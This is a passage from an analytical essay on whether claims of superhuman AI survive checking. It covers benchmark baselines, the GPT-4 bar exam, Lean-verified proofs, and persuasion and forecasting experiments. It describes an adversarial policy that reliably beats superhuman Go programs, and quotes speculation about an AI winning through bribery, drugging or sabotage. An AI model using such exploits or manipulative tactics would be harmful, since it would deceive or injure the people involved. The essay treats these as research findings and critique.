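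Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also adopted the word, saying it offered opportunities for discovery, productivity, security, health and prosperity. The AI researcher David Krueger objected that the word already meant AI so far beyond people that controlling it would be very difficult or impossible. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* reports both statements. If the word covers everything now sold as AI, then superintelligence already exists by definition, and its arrival is no reason to be worried or impressed.

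### Amodei's more definite promise

Some company leaders have described what the AI they promise would be able to do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did so in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote about "powerful AI" and avoided the term "AGI" because he thought it imprecise and burdened with hype.

| What Amodei says powerful AI will do | How someone could check |
|---|---|
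| Be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing | Difficult, since he names no contest and doesn't say how many fields are "most" |
| Prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels | Check the proof and run the software; readers will argue about the novels |
| Work through text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, as a person working remotely does | Give it a remote worker's job |
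| Complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | Set the tasks and see how many it completes |
| Control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | Ask it to run an experiment |
| Take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Time it |
| Run as millions of copies that can work separately or together | Inspect the company's computers |

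He summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Amodei also predicted that biologists with powerful AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate. He expected that progress to include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and preventing Alzheimer's disease. Like Kelly, he thought waiting for experiments would keep the rate from being much higher.

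Amodei's conditions for powerful AI come much closer to a specification than "superintelligence" does. A machine that could write brilliant proofs but needed a person's help every ten minutes would clearly fail them. But he doesn't say by what margin a machine must meet the conditions, how reliably, or who decides, so people could disagree about one that met five of them and half met the others. His medical predictions have a further weakness, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. If cancer is still common in 2036, he can say that powerful AI arrived later than he had hoped, unless people have agreed on when it arrived.

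The essay is also a promise in the sociologists' sense. Its author runs a company that raises money to build the machine he describes, and readers with quite different aims can find something in it to support. He still has a stake in the description, but because it is specific, other people have more ways to show that he was wrong.

### What the critics say

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the vagueness serves a purpose. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that the term lets technology leaders avoid accountability while taking billions in private investment and public money. In their view, talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words look able to run social services or solve climate change, and it gives people an excuse to abandon the existing social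 contract. They say promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to hide.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) makes a similar argument about warnings. He describes talk of superintelligence as an "apparatus of power" that turns questions about layoffs, surveillance and biased software into abstract puzzles about controlling a future mind. In his account, executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology become humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people.

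His examples only partly support this. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on developers of the largest models, requiring them to share technical information with the government. That may have been the wrong priority, but it is an odd result for companies that wanted little regulation. The examples better support his other claim, that officials spent time on hypothetical future systems that they could have spent on present harms.

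Both essays explain who gains from the promise without showing that it is false. Hanna and Bender clearly think it is false, but their evidence has to come from what AI systems can and can't do.

### Does the talk move the money?

The sociologists' evidence is mostly case studies in which people made a promise, money arrived and a field grew. These show how a promise could bring in money, but not how much would have come without it. Researchers are also more likely to study famous promises than the many that nobody funded, so the cases may make promises look more effective than they are.

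*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) comes closer to isolating the effect of a word. It examined 95 companies that changed to an internet-style name during the boom of 1998 and 1999. Their shares rose by about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The rise was similar for companies that did little or no business on the internet, which suggests that investors were reacting to the name. A later study by two of the researchers and other colleagues found that, after the crash, companies' shares rose when they dropped such names, so the effect of this kind of word can reverse over time.

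Meta's investors did not reward its talk of superintelligence in October 2025. Fortune's *AI bubble talk grips the market the c suite not so much* (2025) compares its reception with that of Alphabet, whose shares rose after it reported that quarterly search revenue had grown by 14.5% and cloud revenue by 32%. Meta had announced that it would spend more on data centres in 2026 than the $70 to $72 billion it was spending in 2025, with little immediate revenue to show for its pursuit of superintelligence. This is only one comparison, and investors may have disliked the spending without caring what Zuckerberg called it. But it does show that using the word is neither necessary nor sufficient to raise a company's share price.

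The evidence on research and public belief is weaker still. Meta reorganised its laboratories under the new name, but it was also trying to catch a rival and might have hired the same people for the same work under a different name. Tom's Guide suggests that calling a chatbot superintelligent could make people check its answers less carefully, which is plausible but only a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same chatbot under different names and counting how many planted errors each group caught. They could run a similar test on investors with two versions of a business plan. Without such experiments, the evidence that the word "superintelligence" changes what people do is only correlational. The influence could easily run the other way, with executives adopting grander language because their systems are improving and money is already plentiful.

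### Promises that come true

Even if everyone who uses the term "superintelligence" gains by using it, such a machine could still be built. The history of the term "artificial intelligence" shows why motives are weak evidence on this question. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recounts that John McCarthy and three colleagues used the term in a 1955 funding application for a summer workshop, and that McCarthy chose it largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, a rival field. Sinha argues that the term has misled people ever since by leading them to compare software with human minds. But the field that grew up under that name also produced chess engines that beat every grandmaster. Someone who dismissed the term in 1955 as a fundraising device would have been right about its origin, but wrong to conclude that the field would produce nothing like those engines.

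The word is also common among people who want to stop the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Common Dreams quotes several others who responded to Wang's post by calling for a ban or a pause. Most of them have no AI company to promote. The fourth position can cover them too, since a warning is also a claim about the future meant to change what people do now. But if "promise" covers both requests for investment and demands for prohibition, it covers nearly every statement about a future technology, and the position no longer explains why executives in particular like the word.

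Wang's post was both a warning and good publicity. The statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of it but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. In a follow-up, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang praised Meta for delaying the launch of its Muse model for months and spending more on safety. A reader can reasonably suspect Wang's motives, but finding out whether AI is about to automate AI research would still require looking at what the systems do.

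Leaving "superintelligence" undefined is much less useful to people who want to ban it than to companies that want to build it. A company can raise money to build it without saying what it is, but a court can't punish the company for building it until someone defines it.

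## Do claims of superhuman performance survive checking?

Researchers called AI systems superhuman at particular tasks long before executives began selling "superintelligence", so people can check those earlier claims. The claim has held up for chess engines. Several other claims turned out to be much weaker than they sounded, often because of how the humans in the comparison were chosen, tested or scored.

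### Reading tests

By the early 2020s, AI systems had passed the human baseline on many tests of reading and language. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines whether those systems really read better than people ("NLU" is natural language understanding). The human baseline ranked eighth on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. It ranked 21st on RACE, which uses questions from English exams in Chinese schools, and 30th on SQuAD2.0, which uses questions about Wikipedia passages.

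"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" focuses on two benchmarks, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. On six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, at least one of the five leading systems outscored people. But on nearly all the tasks, people and systems had answered different sets of questions. In BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, systems took the whole test while people answered 100 questions, about 3% of it. People scored 89% and the best of the five systems 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 83% to 95%, so people might have beaten the system on the full test.

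The "human" score also meant different things on different tasks. For one task, researchers averaged individual people's scores. For several others, they took the majority vote of five people, which is a much higher standard. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 94% of the time. In the first version of SQuAD, researchers compared one worker's answers with those of other workers and counted disagreements as errors, which probably made people look worse than they were. Differences in motivation may also have affected the scores, since one task paid $3.60 an hour and others paid $23.75.

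Some of the official answers were wrong. One question asked what affects a change in an object's motion, and the answer key accepted "mass of the object" but rejected "the object's mass". According to another key, it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, though the passage recommends it as a substitute for shampoo. A careful reader loses marks on such questions, while a system trained on similar data can pick up patterns that lead to the official answer even when there is no good reason for it.

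Shortcuts like this can account for much of a system's score. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, some systems did well after seeing only the second sentence, because the people who wrote the false sentences often used words such as "not". On another test, a system called BART answered 76% of questions correctly on material it had seen in training, but under 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared there.

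Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the systems were superhuman, and concluded that without fair tests nobody could claim that people were better either. This seems right, since some of the faults favoured the machines, the majority votes favoured the people, and the net effect is unknown. Today's systems are far stronger than the ones they examined, but showing that a system is superhuman still requires a sound human baseline.

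### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) traced that percentile to a comparison with people who sit the exam in February. Many of them failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. He recalculated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

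| Compared with | Overall percentile | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| People sitting the exam in February | About 90th | |
| People sitting it in July | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's reported score is 298 out of 400 in every row. That is well above the pass mark, which was remarkable for a program in 2023. But compared with the people who passed, who are the ones who go on to practise law, GPT-4 was average overall and poor at the essays, which are probably the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work. Martínez also doubted the essay score itself, because its graders didn't follow the official procedure.

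### What a fair comparison requires

These faults are common. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models and concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of superhuman performance. Researchers often tested few people, recruited whoever was convenient, tested people and models under different conditions, or did not report how uncertain the results were.

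Their checklist covers how researchers designed the human test, whom they recruited, how they ran the test and analysed the results, and what they published. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a related standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the AI's or, if there was no human test, explain why.

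A reader with this information could have spotted the problem with the February bar exam immediately. But completing the checklist doesn't make up for human test-takers a study lacks. A developer who honestly reports that three graduate students took the test has met much of the reporting standard but hasn't shown that the AI beats experts.

Even a comparison with a good baseline usually produces an average, which can hide where a system fails. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) asks what we should say about a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. He distinguishes a system's performance (its score on a particular test) from its capability (the underlying ability that explains the score). We can infer little about capability from a score of 80% unless we know how hard the questions were. Burden's chess program is hypothetical, but researchers had already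 found a very similar case in Go.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Since 2016, the best programs have beaten the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings.

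The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo with a trick. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. The trick also worked against other top programs that the attacker had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

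The attacker usually beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human in ordinary play, and human amateurs beat the attacker, so no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, introduced by KataGo's developers, added positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The second trained attacker and defender against each other over repeated rounds, and the third used a program built on a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which used a variant of the same attack.

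KataGo is still superhuman in the sense most people mean. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against strong players, and one opponent in a thousand learns a trick that beats it 97% of the time. Its average win rate falls only to about 98.9%. But if people can bet on the games and choose who plays, the program will face the trick in every game and lose nearly all of them.

Average strength and worst-case strength are different claims, so a specification has to include who chooses the opponents or the questions. Average strength may be enough for a sparring partner, but an AI that guards a bank's computers needs worst-case strength, because attackers will look for ways to make it fail.

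### One model and two scores

The software around the model also matters. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, which consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation reported two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

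The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, used for every company's models, while the 99.9% came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the record of the game so far that the model can draw on. In a long game, this record can grow longer than a model handles well, so there has to be some way to choose what to keep.

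The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. Both can be right. The standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with rivals, but the higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do with suitable software, which is like letting a person take notes.

The foundation had members of the public play the games for the first time. Each game was solved by some of them, but that doesn't mean the average person would solve them all. The scoring also compares the number of actions a system takes with the number the human players took, so a system that solves a game by trying everything earns little. Because human play sets the level for full marks, Astra's score of 99.9% means that it roughly matched the human standard on these games, but doesn't show whether it was better than people.

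### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

All these comparisons used tasks that people can do. For open problems in mathematics, the baseline is instead people's failure to solve them. In 2026, AI companies announced solutions to hundreds of these problems.

The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The hypothesis states that the function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the share of zeros known to have real part 1/2, excluding those at the negative even numbers, from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The earlier figure is an unusually clear human baseline because it was the best result from decades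 of work. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released what he said was one, written as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. He provided no readable paper. He said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, but admitted three days later that the page count was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also said the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

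Nobody needs to read 17 million lines to trust the result, because a small program called the kernel checks each step against the basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. The kernel follows fixed rules, so using it is quite different from asking one chatbot to check another's work.

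The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

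People still have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is short. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the rest contain the proof. Because the question fits on a page that experts can read, the machine can do work far beyond anyone's ability to follow.

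The proof has become easier to study since then. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account of the ideas, though Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* notes that it was incomplete. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by the end of November nobody had found a serious error, but no independent mathematicians had reviewed the whole argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

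The certificate is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. It is weaker evidence that Claude is a superhuman mathematician, because Alpöge, an expert, guided it for months towards the right approach. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he wrote "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how much each of them contributed.

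### What the checker can't tell you

A computer check can confirm that a proof establishes a particular statement, but not that the statement is the one people cared about. In November 2025, Harmonic announced that its AI had solved problem 124 on a list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that a computer had verified the proof. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* reports that the problem existed in two versions, because Erdős had left out an important condition in two of the three papers where he discussed it. The AI had proved the version without the condition, which follows easily from a known result, though mathematicians had overlooked this for years.

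"Nobody had solved it" is therefore a less impressive baseline than it sounds. It may mean that the best mathematicians tried for a century, or that hardly anyone tried to solve it. It may also be false. Ten days before Harmonic's announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, but GPT-5 had found solutions that were already on the internet and had attracted no attention.

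The readable paper may also differ from the verified code. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how liquids and gases flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code didn't correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But nobody had verified the argument that mathematicians would read in the paper.

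People can also disagree about what a verified statement achieves. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page manuscript for about a month while they checked it, largely by comparing the Lean code with the written claims. OpenAI described one part of the material as a "completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit replies that the construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. He is only one critic, but no proof checker could settle this disagreement because it concerns what the mathematics is about.

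Checking a proof also doesn't establish where its ideas came from. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on Navier–Stokes and accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denies it. If they were right, the proof would be no less valid, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model could do without their work.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, came with a Lean certificate for every result. The company's next release, on 6 October, was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written mostly by a model the company hadn't released.

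OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others to deal with faulty proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. People have therefore found problems in about 2% of the manuscripts, but the true error rate could be much higher, since few people have read most of them.

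Lean proofs cover about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the results without Lean proofs may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who also checked the Riemann proof, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors that may be serious.

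In October, OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. This result follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, under which every zero with a positive real part has a real part of exactly 1/2. The November proof of the hypothesis therefore shows that the October result was true, but not that the model's argument for it was sound.

The manuscripts are in one way better evidence about AI than the Riemann proof. Most of the results came from a single prompt, without months of expert guidance, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026). Judging the model's reliability also requires knowing how often it failed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of results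 answered one problem, the model produced something worth publishing about 9% of the time. That rate would be astonishing if experts had seriously tried and failed to solve these problems.

But we don't know how many were like that. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. If so, people have no track record on those questions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would let mathematicians see how hard the whole set was. OpenAI hasn't published its prompts either.

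### Judges who know less than the system

Mathematicians have to check the results without a Lean proof by reading them, and this is going badly. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the paper on a problem he had long found interesting, and said that as a journal referee he would have rejected it immediately because he couldn't follow it.

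These are sensible reactions to bad writing, but they aren't good evidence that the mathematics is wrong. Anyone who judged Alpöge's code by its style would have thrown it away too. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and trust a fluent, well-organised paper that contains a sign error.

An AI can help with the reading. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most striking results, and the model's answer described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This doesn't show that the result is false, because a weaker model may be unable to follow a stronger one's work. AI reviewers are more useful when they point to a particular mistake that people can confirm. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician's 940-page, human-written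 proof of the same hypothesis appeared, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Weak judges can make a huge lead look small. Suppose an AI's answer is really better than an expert's with probability q, and the judges recognise the better answer with probability a. The AI's share of wins is then

w = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

If the AI is always better and the judges are right 90% of the time, it wins 90% of the comparisons. If the work is so advanced that the judges are right only 55% of the time, it wins 55%, which looks like a narrow lead. If the judges are guessing, the AI wins half the time however good or bad it is. If they tend to prefer familiar-looking answers, they can be right less than half the time, and an AI that is always better will then lose most of the comparisons.

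Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The majority of 101 independent judges, each right 55% of the time, will be right about 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 55% of the time.

Researchers could measure a by giving mathematicians a mixture of manuscripts, some with arguments that Lean has verified and some with planted errors, and seeing how often they can tell which is which. If they did little better than chance, their opinions of the unverified manuscripts would deserve little weight. The test would be imperfect, because the arguments that OpenAI's model formalised may be easier to follow than the rest, but it would be much better than assuming that experts can tell them apart.

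Checking a claim of superhuman performance requires some cases where the right answer is known. Games and formal proofs provide these immediately, while medicine and forecasting provide them slowly, as patients recover and events happen. People still dispute whether any AI is superhuman at forecasting. There may never be such cases for advice on how to run a company or a country. A government that follows an AI's strategy can see how things turned out, but not what would have happened under the strategy its own advisers preferred.

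## How much room is there above human performance?

However clever a machine is, it can beat people only by a little at tasks where they are already near the limit of what is possible. For example, a government that could judge its AI's strategy perfectly might still gain little from it, because its own advisers might already be close to the best strategy available. A superhuman machine could do things nobody has ever seen at tasks where people are far below the limit. Much of the disagreement about superhuman AI is therefore about which tasks leave room for improvement, and how much.

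People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so it has no room above human performance. Chess has plenty, but this became clear only when engines began to beat grandmasters easily. Top Go players used to think they were one or two stones below perfect play (each stone is roughly an extra move at the start). After playing AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, they thought the gap was more like three or four. People who have only competed with one another have no good way to tell how far they are from perfect play.

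### Rich domains

Yudkowsky thinks almost every real task leaves room for surprises. *Rich domain*, a reference entry on this idea, calls a domain "rich" relative to human intelligence if it has too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for people to search for all the best ones, and if people don't understand its workings well enough to easily rule out someone reaching a particular goal. The entry ranks noughts and crosses on paper as the least rich domain and the real world as the richest. Noughts and crosses between two people in a room ranks above Go on paper, because the players can do more than draw noughts and crosses.

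A companion entry, *Real is rich*, applies this to chess. To win a real game, a player could annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, swap the pieces while he isn't looking, or sabotage the cameras to make him look like a cheater. The entry claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or might be for all we know. Because "almost all" is vague, it adds that for nearly any superintelligence, people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they can't foresee all its possible strategies.

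The chess example shows that a player has more options than the rules suggest, but most of them would get the player disqualified, so they add no headroom to chess played by the rules. Such options matter more in war and business, where the rules are looser and often nobody enforces them.

Having many options also doesn't guarantee that any of them is much better than the ones people already know. Someone choosing six lottery numbers from 49 has about 14 million options, all equally likely to win. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a clever enough player could tamper with the machine that draws the balls.

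### Two predictions that could fail

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite view. They think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. In many other tasks, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random. They think people are already close to that limit.

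"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

This is unusually definite for the debate over superhuman AI, because it names the tasks and says something about the reference class. It still leaves "meaningfully" open. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.)

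The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting claim is about predicting events, while Yudkowsky's claim is about causing them. An AI that could forecast an election no better than a good team of people might still find an unexpected way to win it. Both views bear on persuasion, because winning an election usually means changing people's minds.

### Debaters, canvassers and a faster typist

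The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

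The researchers tried to help the human persuaders perform at their best. The best in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics by vote and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

| Persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
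| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap narrowed, but the debaters improved by only one point, which could have been chance. Across the first two experiments, the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

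So there was a good deal of room above even world-class debaters in this task, and it came from the speed and length of the AI's messages. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write them, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of people and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

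This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed, though an important human limitation, is irrelevant in most areas. It also weakens the case that the result shows a deeper understanding of people, since an AI limited to human speed was no better than a good debater.

A team of debaters might have closed the gap. Each debater in the experiments worked alone, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people who could otherwise have used prepared answers. A searchable folder of good arguments would surely count as "simple automated tools", so the researchers haven't tested the strongest opponent the prediction allows.

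### Does giving to charity count?

Participants in the first three experiments gave up nothing by changing their opinions, so those experiments don't test persuasion against self-interest. The fourth comes closer, because each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

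Donating the pound is against self-interest in the narrowest sense, because it leaves the giver a pound poorer. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. That seems right, since someone who gives a pound to help children may be doing what they want with it. The result therefore doesn't refute the prediction.

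A better test would offer people something that is plainly bad for them. For example, researchers could give each participant £10 and have a persuader urge them to swap it for a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £50. The ticket would show these odds and be worth £5 on average. If many more people swapped after talking to an AI than after talking to a team of experienced salespeople with prepared answers, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. If the AI and the team did equally well, the £1 result would seem to be specific to charity.

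Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later in the first two experiments and five in the third, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants were offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect. A campaign would probably have to keep talking to people, which favours persuaders that can hold very many conversations at once.

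### What a perfect forecaster would score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.21. One who says 60% averages 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster can't average below 0.21 on such questions, so if people are already within ten percentage points of the true chance, their average score can improve by at most 0.01.

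But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen the candidates' private polls might be able to say 95%. Part of what looks like irreducible error is therefore only missing information, and AI can read far more than people can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that the company's agent read election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. It says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week, so speed matters here as it did in the persuasion experiments.

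Small advantages are also hard to detect. In the example, the perfect forecaster leads by an average of 0.01 per question, but luck shifts the lead on a single question by about 0.09. The average lead would reach two standard errors only after roughly 340 such questions.

### From a leaky claim to a won cup

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety released a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o and called it superhuman. It had tested the bot on questions whose answers were already known, and critics objected that those answers could have leaked. A web search for articles published before a minister resigned may return one that was later updated to say "former minister", and the answer may also have been in the model's training data.

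A small leak can reverse a result. Suppose the crowd's average Brier score is 0.15 and the bot's, without leaked answers, is 0.16. If the bot finds the answer to one question in ten and scores a perfect 0 on those, its average falls to 0.144 and it appears to beat the crowd. The only sure protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this in tournaments between bots and professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of bots lost to a team of professionals by about 20 points per question on the site's scale, where zero means the teams are equal. In spring 2026, the bots lost to a team of ten professionals by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. This comparison comes closest to the prediction's terms because it combined the professionals' forecasts into a team forecast, but it covered only 99 questions,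 many of them unrelated to geopolitics. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot.

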